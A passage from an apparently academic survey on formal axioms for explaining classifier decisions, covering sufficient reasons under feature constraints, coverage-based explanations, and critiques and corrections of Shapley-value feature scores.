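| Method | Literals | Instances of other classes excluded | Instances of the same class covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
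| Anchors | 4.16 | 96% | 26% | 62.0 |
| Shortest sample reason | 2.36 | 100% | 10% | 1.36 |
| Fast algorithm (2025) | 3.44 | 100% | 5% | 0.15 |
| CovAXp | 2.48 | 100% | 13% | 0.11 |

Anchors' rule had exceptions in 256 cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which generates its own inputs and doesn't aim for perfection on the training data. Its rules also cover more instances of the same class, so a person can apply them to more cases. But they are longer on average than those of the other three methods, so allowing exceptions did not make them shorter.

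The other three methods give explanations that have no exceptions on the sample, but these explanations can also contradict each other. The methods satisfy feasibility, success and irreducibility, so by the theorem they cannot satisfy coherence on every sample. The experiment did not measure how often their explanations for different classes apply to the same input.

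## What changes when some combinations of values are impossible?

A sample leaves out many inputs that could occur, but other inputs, such as a pregnant man, are missing from every sample because they can't occur. The axioms so far treat these impossible inputs like any others, so a reason has to guarantee the class for them too. Cooper and Amgoud redefine sufficient reasons for cases where we know which combinations of values are impossible, and this changes what it means for a reason to be minimal.

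### Impossible inputs and dependent values

Cooper and Amgoud distinguish integrity constraints from dependency constraints. An integrity constraint, such as "men cannot be pregnant", rules out every instance that combines those two values. A dependency constraint, such as "a person who is pregnant is a woman", links values. Formally, E → E′ is a dependency constraint if every possible instance that contains E also contains E′. Both examples express the same fact, but removing inputs changes which sets of literals guarantee the class, while a dependency can make one reason follow from another.

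Earlier work dealt only with removing inputs. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, require a reason to guarantee the class only for possible inputs. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A". Gorji and Rubin prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a reason of this new kind, so the shortest reason never gets longer. One can compute the new reasons by assigning all impossible inputs to the class in question and then running any algorithm for ordinary sufficient reasons.

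*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) extracts the constraints from a dataset. In one of its examples, people whose relationship is "husband" or "wife" always have the same marital status, so an explanation that includes the relationship can omit marital status. The method assumes that the dataset is trustworthy. If a rule holds there only by coincidence, the shortened explanation could be false for a new person.

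### Reasons that add nothing

Cooper and Amgoud use two small classifiers to show what goes wrong. Both have the features f₁ and f₂, and the input (1, 0) is impossible:

| f₁ | f₂ | "f₁ or f₂" | "not f₁" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under "f₁ or f₂", the ordinary sufficient reason for the decision on (0, 0) is {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. If (1, 0) is impossible, {f₂ = 0} is enough, because (0, 0) is the only possible input with f₂ = 0. The shorter reason is an improvement because the classifier returns f₂ on all three possible inputs.

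For the classifier "not f₁", the ordinary sufficient reason for the decision on (0, 0) is {f₁ = 0}. If (1, 0) is impossible, {f₂ = 0} becomes a second sufficient reason, although the classifier does not use f₂. This second reason, which Cooper and Amgoud call superfluous, guarantees the class only because f₂ = 0 now implies f₁ = 0.

The paper's next classifier returns 1 for anyone who is female or pregnant. Its decision for a pregnant woman has two reasons, {female} and {pregnant}, but the second is redundant because it applies only to women. Discarding inputs did not create the problem here, since the decision would have the same two reasons if men could be pregnant.

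The number of such reasons can grow very quickly. Suppose that 20 committee members vote on a motion, which passes if at least half of them vote yes. A classifier receives the 20 votes and the recorded result, but it ignores the votes and returns the result. If all 20 members vote yes, {result = passed} is a sufficient reason, but so is any set of ten yes votes, because ten is the minimum needed to pass the motion. There are 184,756 such sets.

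This is a case of Cooper and Amgoud's general example, in which the last of n features is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are. The number of extra reasons is C(n − 1, ⌊n/2⌋), which nearly doubles with each added feature. (The paper prints C(n, ⌊n/2⌋), but the extra reasons draw on only n − 1 features.)

### Keeping the reasons that cover the most

Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to compare reasons by the possible inputs they cover. A partial assignment E is a coverage-based explanation of the decision on x when:

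1. E ⊆ x.
2. κ(y) = κ(x) for every possible instance y that contains E.
3. No other partial assignment that meets conditions 1 and 2 covers all the possible instances that E covers and at least one more.

Applied to the examples, the definition gives:

| Decision | Reason | Possible inputs covered | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) under "f₁ or f₂" | f₂ = 0 | 1 | yes |
| | f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0 | 1 | yes |
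| (0, 0) under "not f₁" | f₁ = 0 | 2 | yes |
| | f₂ = 0 | 1 | no |
| Pregnant woman | female | 2 | yes |
| | pregnant | 1 | no |
| Unanimous vote | result = passed | 616,666 | yes |
| | any ten yes votes | 1,024 | no |

A reason can stay even if another reason covers more inputs. In Susan's table, {blood type = A} covers three cells and {weight = over} covers four, but both stay because each covers a cell that the other does not.

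Two reasons can also cover the same inputs, as in the first two rows. Cooper and Amgoud therefore add two stricter types. A minimal coverage-based explanation contains no smaller coverage-based explanation. This requirement rules out {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0}. A preferred explainer returns only one of the minimal explanations that cover the same inputs. If {f₁ = 1, f₂ = 1} and {f₃ = 1} imply each other, it returns one of them, not necessarily the shorter one.

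### Fewer literals or more inputs?

When every combination of values is possible, one reason can cover more than another only by being a proper subset of it, so the minimal coverage-based explanations are the ordinary subset-minimal sufficient reasons. With constraints, a reason can cover more than another without being a subset of it, and can even have more literals.

Gorji and Rubin found an example in data on head injuries. They divided age into seven bands and gave each band its own yes-or-no feature. For one patient in band 1, two reasons guaranteed the predicted outcome. Both included the same two clinical findings, but one added "band 1" and the other added "not band 6" and "not band 7". The second reason has one more literal and covers patients in bands 1 to 5. Neither reason contains the other, so both are minimal by subset, but only the longer one is minimal by coverage.

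Gorji and Rubin decided against requiring the widest coverage because doing so can eliminate shorter reasons. They return both the shorter reasons and those with the widest coverage. Cooper and Amgoud also want explanations to be concise, but they remove unnecessary literals only after comparing coverage.

The strongest case for their order comes from fairness. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, call a decision fair if at least one of its minimal coverage-based explanations mentions no protected feature. They describe an adoption agency that uses three features: whether the child is the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is the same race as the second (s₂), and whether the parents are the same race as each other (s). In the example, the agency may legitimately favour parents of the child's race but may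 not discriminate against mixed-race couples, so s is protected.

If two of these features are true, the third must be too, so only five combinations are possible. The agency approves a couple if s₁ and s₂ are both true, or if both are false and s is true. Within the five possible combinations, it therefore approves exactly the couples of the same race.

When all three people are of the same race, {s₁ = 1, s₂ = 1} and {s = 1} both guarantee approval and are minimal by subset. The agency could cite the first and appear fair. But {s = 1} also covers couples of one race who adopt a child of another, so it is the only coverage-based explanation, and it reveals the discrimination.

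Cooper and Bousdira use all the minimal explanations for this test, rather than a preferred explainer. If a protected feature always has the same value as an unprotected one, a reason based on either covers the same inputs, and a preferred explainer might return only the unfair reason, which is based on the protected feature.

### The cost of comparing coverage

Discarding impossible inputs doesn't necessarily make reasons harder to compute, because Gorji and Rubin's method reduces the task to computing ordinary reasons. Comparing coverage does make the task harder. Removing each literal in turn is enough to test whether an ordinary reason is minimal, but a reason with wider coverage may share no literal with the one being tested, so the search must also consider other parts of the instance.

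Cooper and Amgoud prove that testing whether a valid reason is coverage-based is Π₂ᵖ-complete, one level above co-NP in the standard hierarchy of complexity classes. A reason passes this test if, for every potential rival, some input shows that the rival fails. Their algorithm for finding an explanation starts with the whole instance and repeatedly switches to a valid reason with strictly wider coverage. Each switch reduces the number of the instance's literals that the reason implies, so with n features the algorithm needs at most n tests. Removing unnecessary literals takes up to 2n further calls to an ordinary logic solver.

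When we explain a whole class, some minimal sets may cover only impossible inputs. The 2022 version of feasibility excludes these sets if we require each reason to be part of a possible instance of the class. Existing tools list every set and then delete the unwanted ones. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, instead store all the sets in one decision diagram and filter it without listing them.

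Coverage is easier to compare on a sample. With m sampled instances, finding a coverage-based explanation still takes polynomial time, but of order m²n², compared with mn² for an ordinary sample reason. For 10,000 instances and 30 features, m²n² is 90 billion and mn² is nine million.

### Which properties hold

Cooper and Amgoud compare the types of explanation on seven properties. Four of these, success, non-triviality, irreducibility and coherence, adapt earlier axioms to possible instances. The other three are new:

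- **Consistency:** every explanation respects the constraints.
- **Independence:** no decision gets two explanations of which one implies the other but not vice versa.
- **Non-equivalence:** no decision gets two explanations that cover the same instances.

Every type satisfies success, non-triviality and consistency. Consistency is automatic because every explanation is part of a possible instance. The types differ on the remaining four properties:

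| Explanation | Irreducibility | Coherence | Independence | Non-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason, all inputs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sufficient reason, possible inputs | yes | yes | no | no |
| Coverage-based | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimal coverage-based | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Preferred coverage-based | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sample reason | yes | no | no | no |
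| Coverage-based, sample | no | no | no | no |
| Minimal coverage-based, sample | yes | no | no | no |
| Preferred coverage-based, sample | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first "yes" in the top row is correct only if impossible inputs count. The paper defines irreducibility over possible instances, and by that definition {f₁ = 0, f₂ = 0} is not irreducible for the classifier "f₁ or f₂", because {f₂ = 0} is enough on its own. This does not affect the main result, which is that only the preferred explainer that checks all possible inputs satisfies all seven properties.

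Every type of explanation based on a sample violates coherence. Cooper and Amgoud show this with a sample of four second-hand cars. Three have high power, are white or blue, and are expensive. The fourth has medium power, is red, and is not expensive. {power = high} is a coverage-based explanation for an expensive car and {colour = red} is one for the cheap car, but a red car with high power would match both. The minimal and preferred types were bound to fail in some such way, because success, irreducibility and coherence cannot all hold on samples.

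Constraints can remove some of these contradictions. In the zoo data, {milk = 1} for mammals and {feathers = 1} for birds no longer violate coherence if we add the constraint that no animal has both. But this works only if the constraint is true. Cooper and Amgoud imagine explaining that a mouse is a mammal because it nurses its young, and that an eagle is not one because it lays eggs. The platypus does both, so no true constraint can make these explanations coherent.

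### Coverage and general literals

Coverage-based explanations are still parts of the instance, so they satisfy feasibility and contain only simple literals. No constraints link Susan's blood type and weight, and her explanations are still {blood type = A} and {weight = over}. The definition excludes blood type in {A, B} because that is not a partial assignment.

In the head-injury example, the simple literals "not band 6" and "not band 7" together mean "age in bands 1 to 5", which is a general literal. This doesn't contradict the point above, because Gorji and Rubin had replaced the age feature with seven yes-or-no features, a common technique called one-hot encoding. The encoding adds the constraint that exactly one of the seven is true.

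Cooper and Amgoud do not discuss what this encoding does to their definition, but we can work it out for Susan under classifier 1, again leaving out her age. Her blood type becomes four yes-or-no features and her weight becomes three. Her instance now contains the literals AB = no and O = no. Five reasons are minimal by subset, and comparing coverage removes {A = yes}. Two of the other four, {over = yes} and {under = no, normal = no}, cover the same patients, so a preferred explainer returns three reasons:

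- {AB = no, O = no}, which means blood type in {A, B}
- {over = yes}, or its equivalent
- {O = no, normal = no}, which means blood type in {A, B, AB} and weight in {under, over}

These are the three widest general terms for Susan, including the one that Ji and Darwiche leave out because it uses an unnecessary feature. They match because we can write any general literal that is true of an instance as a list of the values it excludes, and the encoded instance contains a "no" for each of those values. Comparing coverage after the encoding is therefore the same as comparing general terms before it.

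Some combinations of values are also impossible when a classifier turns numerical features into yes-or-no conditions. *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, by Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, gives the example of S > 30 and S > 20, where the first condition implies the second. If S > 20 is enough for a decision, then so is S > 30, and both explanations are subset-minimal. Comparing the inputs they cover keeps only S > 20, provided that some possible input has a value of S between the two thresholds.

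Whether feasibility excludes "blood type A or B" thus depends on how blood type is encoded. The patients and their classes are the same in both encodings, but only the one-hot encoding allows the more informative explanation.

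## How do axioms for feature scores differ from axioms for reasons?

Every explanation of Susan's result so far has been a set of literals or features. Many widely used explainers instead give each feature a numerical score. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that income contributed 0.4 to the decision and age 0.1. These scores have their own axioms, most of which come from cooperative game theory, the study of how members of a group should share what they earn together.

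### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule for sharing in 1953. Let N be a set of n players, which here are features, and let v be a value function that assigns a number to every subset of N. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum is over all subsets S that do not contain i. In other words, the features join one at a time, and φᵢ is the average change in v when i joins, taken over all possible orders. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that no other way of scoring features satisfies these four axioms:

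- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- **Symmetry:** two features that always change v by the same amount get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes v scores zero.
- **Additivity:** the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

To apply the formula to a classifier, we have to choose v. SHAP, a popular tool that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, takes v(S) to be the classifier's average output when the features in S have the instance's values and the others vary. For Susan, let "yes" count as 1 and "no" as 0, and let the 12 cells for patients of 55 and over be equally likely:

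| Features fixed at Susan's values | Average, classifier 1 | Average, classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Blood type | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under classifier 1, her blood type adds 0.25 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its score is 0.125. Her weight gets the same score. Under classifier 2, each feature scores about 0.083.

The two classifiers give Susan the same simple sufficient reasons but different scores. The scores differ only because the classifiers have different numbers of "no" cells. With k such cells, each feature scores k/24, so the 63 classifiers that share her simple reasons produce six different pairs of scores. Suppose a third classifier returns "no" only for patients with type O who are underweight or of normal weight. It gives Susan the same scores as classifier 2, but her friend with type O and a normal weight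 gets "no" from it and "yes" from classifier 2. Susan therefore cannot tell from the scores which other values would have given her the same result.

### What a score of zero means

The null player axiom is about v, so its meaning depends on how we average over the features outside S. We can average only over inputs that occur with the fixed values, or we can let the other features vary as they do in the whole population, regardless of the fixed values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* calls the first version observational and the second interventional. Only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a feature that the classifier ignores.

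Cooper and Amgoud's classifier "not f₁", for which the input (1, 0) is impossible, shows the difference. If the three possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 2/3. For the decision on (0, 0), fixing f₂ = 0 in the observational version raises the average to 1, because (0, 0) is the only possible input with f₂ = 0. As a result, f₁ and f₂ each score 1/6, although the classifier never uses f₂. In the interventional version, f₁ scores 1/3 and f₂ scores zero, but the calculation requires the classifier's output for the impossible input.

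Defining sufficient reasons requires the same choice about impossible inputs. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a zero Shapley score depends entirely on the value function.

### An influence measure for features with many values

In game theory a player is either present or absent, whereas a feature can have many values. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, designed axioms for such features. Their measure gives the influence of a feature on a whole set of classified inputs rather than on one person's result.

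Their symmetry axiom has two parts. Renaming the features must not affect the scores, and neither must renaming the values of a feature, such as swapping "type A" and "type O" throughout the data. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to any feature that never affects the class. Datta and colleagues prove that if we add additivity to these two, every score must be zero. The argument can be followed on Susan's table:

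1. Take a classifier that returns "yes" in a single cell. Renaming values can move the "yes" to any other cell, so blood type has the same influence, say t, wherever the cell is.
2. Now take a classifier that returns "yes" for everyone of normal weight and "no" for everyone else. It is the sum of four single-cell classifiers, one for each blood type, so by additivity the influence of blood type is 4t.
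3. This classifier ignores blood type, so 4t = 0 and t = 0.
4. Every classifier is a sum of single-cell classifiers, so blood type always scores zero. The same argument works for weight.

This conflict arises even when every feature has only two values, unlike the conflict between feasibility and sceptical validity. The Shapley value avoids it by treating the instance's own value differently from the others.

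Datta and colleagues replace additivity with an axiom called disjoint union. If we measure a feature's influence on the same "yes" inputs with two separate sets of "no" inputs, the two results must add up to its influence when we combine the "no" inputs. The same must hold with "yes" and "no" swapped. Up to a constant factor, only one measure then satisfies the axioms:

χᵢ = the number of ordered pairs of inputs that differ only in feature i and have different classes.

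For patients of 55 and over, blood type scores 14 and weight scores 8 under classifier 1, while both score 8 under classifier 2.

These counts depend on how finely we divide a feature. If we split "overweight" into two bands that classifier 1 treats alike, the count for weight rises from 8 to 14, the same as for blood type. Simple sufficient reasons have a similar weakness.

Datta and colleagues tested a version of the measure on Google's advertising system. They simulated 1,200 users with 12 combinations of gender, age and language, and collected 32,451 advertisements. The three features had similar influence overall (0.124 for gender, 0.120 for age and 0.141 for language). For individual advertisements, language had the highest score, on a Spanish-language advertisement that Google showed only to users who had chosen Spanish. The measure thus detected an obvious effect, but Datta and colleagues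 describe the results as illustrative.

### Scores from data alone

Real data may contain no two inputs that differ in only one feature, in which case χ is zero for every feature. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, propose scores for a single instance that avoid this problem and still need no access to the classifier. They point out that methods that query the classifier may have to use nonsensical inputs, such as pregnant men.

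Their measures treat each instance as a point in space and satisfy six axioms:

- **Shift invariance:** moving all the points by the same amount changes no score.
- **Rotation and reflection faithfulness:** rotating or reflecting the data does the same to the scores.
- **Continuity:** the scores vary continuously with the positions of the points.
- **Flip invariance:** swapping the two class labels changes no score.
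- **Monotonicity:** adding a point with a higher value of a feature cannot lower that feature's score if the point has the instance's class, and cannot raise it if the point has the other class.
- **Non-bias:** if the other points have random labels, every feature's expected score is zero.

A measure satisfies all six if and only if it has the form

φ(x) = Σ (y − x) × α(‖y − x‖) × s(y),

where the sum is over the other points y in the data, s(y) is 1 if y has the same class as x and −1 if not, and α is any non-negative function of distance. Suppose a bank refuses a 60-year-old, and the data also contain a refused 70-year-old and an approved 40-year-old. With α = 1, the score for age is 10 × 1 + (−20) × (−1) = 30. The positive score means that, in these data, being older goes with refusal.

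The axioms leave the choice of α open, and they suit only some kinds of data. Sliwinski and colleagues acknowledge that monotonicity does not easily apply to values without a natural order. We could number the blood types from 1 to 4, but another numbering could reverse the sign of the score. Rotation mixes features, so it also requires a common scale, and there is no obvious way to equate a year of age with a kilogram of weight.

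Pixels have a common scale. In a test on 12,156 pictures of happy and sad faces, Sliwinski and colleagues changed the pixels of one happy face in the direction of its scores, and the person seemed to smile more widely. The scores for a tilted face made no sense, probably because the data contained few similar pictures.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compared Shapley scores with sufficient reasons. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason. Relevance is a stricter condition than not being a dummy, since a feature can be irrelevant to one person's result but affect someone else's. They found that irrelevant features can get higher scores than relevant ones, and a relevant feature can score zero.

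*Explainability is Not a Game* (2024) gives an example in which one feature has three values. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will do. It predicts one for every honours student. For non-honours arts students, it predicts seven if they come from an urban household and four if they do not. It predicts zero for everyone else. For an honours science student from an urban household, honours status guarantees a prediction of one whatever her other features are, so {honours} is her only sufficient reason, and her household and subject are irrelevant.

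*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* calculates the score for honours status, with all 12 kinds of student equally likely:

| Features already fixed | Average before | Average after fixing honours | Change | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17/12 | 1 | −5/12 | 1/3 |
| Urban | 5/3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| Sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/6 |
| Urban, sciences | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1/3 |

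The weighted changes cancel, so the student's honours status scores zero. Her household scores 0.083 and her subject scores −0.5. A reader would conclude that her subject mattered most and that her honours status didn't matter.

The averages depend on the numbers 4 and 7, but the problem also occurs with two classes. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, an earlier version of the same article, checked all 65,534 classifiers with two classes and four two-valued features, except those that ignore their input. The last column follows from their counts:

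| Problem | Classifiers with at least one such decision | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% | 0.2% |

The rankings ignore whether a score is positive or negative. Counting classifiers rather than decisions makes the worst errors look more common than they are, because each classifier makes 16 decisions and is counted if such an error occurs for just one of them. Trained classifiers are not a random sample of all possible ones, so neither column estimates how often SHAP misleads people in practice.

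### Do the examples refute Shapley scores?

One reply is that the two methods measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, consider this reply and respond that irrelevant features should have no importance, because one never needs to change them to get another class. This is true, but Shapley scores divide up the difference between the prediction and the average; they don't measure what would preserve the class. For the honours student, that difference is 1 − 17/12 = −5/12. Her subject contributes to it, since fixing her subject lowers the average from 17/12 to 1/2. The null player axiom therefore holds in the example, and −0.5 is the correct score for her subject's share of the difference. However, someone might wrongly read her honours score of zero as proof that her honours status made no difference.

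One could also object that the examples are tiny and artificial. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* answers this with models that have continuous inputs and outputs and whose scores are misleading in the same way. It also quotes defenders of SHAP who cite the tool's role in scientific discoveries and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations, and it responds that popularity does not establish rigour. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which is not part of this debate, lists misleading scores for certain models among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

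The critics have since narrowed their claim. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". By 2025, *The Explanation Game* attributed the flaws solely to the value function and kept Shapley's formula.

### Corrected scores

The corrected value function sets v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the class, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. The honours student's status now scores 1, and her other features score 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. Renaming the classes doesn't change the scores, so they work for classes such as "mammal" and "bird" that have no numerical value.

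For Susan, with her age left out, blood type and weight each score 0.5 under both classifiers, and under all 63, because the new value function depends only on which of her features are enough to determine the decision. The correction removes misleading scores, but it also removes the only information that Shapley scores gave about the rest of the table. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves that classifiers with identical predictions have identical corrected scores. The converse is false, since Susan's two classifiers have identical corrected scores but different predictions.

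In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) raise the related objection that corrected scores neglect the contribution of sets of features that do not guarantee the class. Fixing such a set may still rule out many of the inputs that would change the class. They propose two further scores that measure how effectively each feature rules out these inputs.

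Correct scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers. A score that is zero for irrelevant features and no others would show which features are relevant, so we cannot expect to calculate one both quickly and exactly. The tool nuSHAP therefore estimates the corrected scores, and for complex classifiers it checks sufficiency only on a sample.

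*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* compares the feature rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, 0.70 for the other decision tree, and 0.53 or less on the remaining nine datasets, with a low of 0 for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The paper finds "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is too strong given the high agreement for the two decision trees. These figures show that the choice of value function and estimation method matters in practice, but disagreement alone cannot show which ranking is better.

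### Scores built from sufficient reasons

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, start from a practical problem. One sufficient reason may leave out features that also mattered, but a complete list of reasons can be too long to read. They turn the list into scores in three ways:

- **Holler-Packel index:** the number of sufficient reasons that contain the feature.
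- **Deegan-Packel index:** the same count, but a reason with k features counts as 1/k.
- **Responsibility index:** 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest reason that contains the feature.

With all 24 instances of classifier 1, Susan's sufficient reasons are {age, blood type} and {age, weight}, and her scores are:

| Score | Age | Blood type | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, average output | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
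| Shapley, corrected | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Holler-Packel | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the responsibility index fails to single out her age, which occurs in both reasons.

All three indices satisfy symmetry and a null feature axiom, which gives a score of zero to features that occur in no reason. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices also satisfy minimal monotonicity. Under this axiom, a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it, and doesn't fall when the feature gains a reason without losing any. Biradar and colleagues single out one index by adding an efficiency axiom that fixes the total of the scores. If the total must equal the number of reasons, only the Deegan-Packel index satisfies all the axioms. If it must equal the number of times that features occur in reasons, only the Holler-Packel index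 does. Choosing between the two indices therefore means choosing a total, and each total is just the sum of that index's scores.

The responsibility index needs different axioms. Its version of monotonicity favours features in small reasons, and a feature must score 1 if the only reason containing it is that feature alone. A further axiom, contraction, prevents features from gaining importance when we merge them into one.

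Biradar and colleagues also prove that the scores cannot always add up to 1 if they satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and the null feature axiom. Susan's table for patients of 55 and over shows why. If {blood type} were the only reason for a decision, every other feature would score zero and blood type would have to score 1. Susan has {weight} as a second reason, but the reasons that contain blood type are the same, so blood type must still score 1. By the same argument, her weight must also score 1, so the total is 2. The corrected Shapley scores do add up to 1, so they must violate minimal monotonicity. Susan's blood type scores only 0.5 because her weight would have been enough without it.

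Any of these scores can hide which features work together. If a decision has the reasons {1, 2} and {3, 4}, all four features get equal scores, and they get the same scores if the reasons are {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

In their experiments, Biradar and colleagues used classifiers that Slack and colleagues had designed in 2020 to fool LIME and SHAP. Such a classifier decides by race or gender alone when an input looks like real data. When an input looks artificial, as many of those that LIME and SHAP generate do, it uses harmless features instead. The table gives the share of people for whom each method ranked the sensitive feature first:

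| Data and target of the attack | Method under attack | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk (race), LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Criminal risk (race), SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Credit (gender), LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit (gender), SHAP | 0% | 93% | 87% | 87% |

The new scores detect the bias better, but ties inflate the responsibility index's results. In the first row, that index also ranked each of two harmless features first for 60.1% of people, compared with 15.7% for the other two indices. The attacks targeted LIME and SHAP, so the experiment does not show whether someone could design a classifier to fool the new scores.

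### Which axioms have a counterpart?

The null player and null feature axioms resemble relevance, which keeps irrelevant literals out of reasons. The converse requirement, that every relevant feature gets a non-zero score, resembles exhaustivity. Corrected scores satisfy both requirements, with relevance defined for one decision instead of a whole class. Efficiency resembles success, because it prevents a method from giving every feature zero when there is something to explain. However, efficiency also fixes the exact total of the scores, which has no equivalent for a set of reasons.

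Symmetry has no counterpart among the axioms for reasons. An explainer could return only {weight = over} for Susan and still satisfy success, feasibility, validity and irreducibility, although her blood type would have been an equally good reason. Additivity has no counterpart either, because it depends on adding outputs, and class names cannot be added. Sliwinski and colleagues' monotonicity differs from the axiom of the same name for explainers that use samples. A new data point can move a score slightly up or down, whereas a single counterexample makes a sample reason invalid.

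Among the axioms for feature scores, irreducibility has only a weak counterpart, the null feature axiom. This axiom excludes features that occur in no reason, but it does not exclude combinations with unnecessary members. Coherence has no counterpart because a score does not guarantee a class, so two people in different classes can have identical scores without contradiction.

Feasibility has no direct counterpart among the axioms for feature scores, because a feature's score does not specify a value to compare with the instance. Scores therefore avoid the conflict over "blood type A or B", but they cannot express that statement, or even "blood type = A". Datta and colleagues come closest with a variant that scores individual values, such as gender being "female", instead of whole features. This variant could score blood types A and B separately, but high scores for both would not guarantee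 that either is enough for a "yes".
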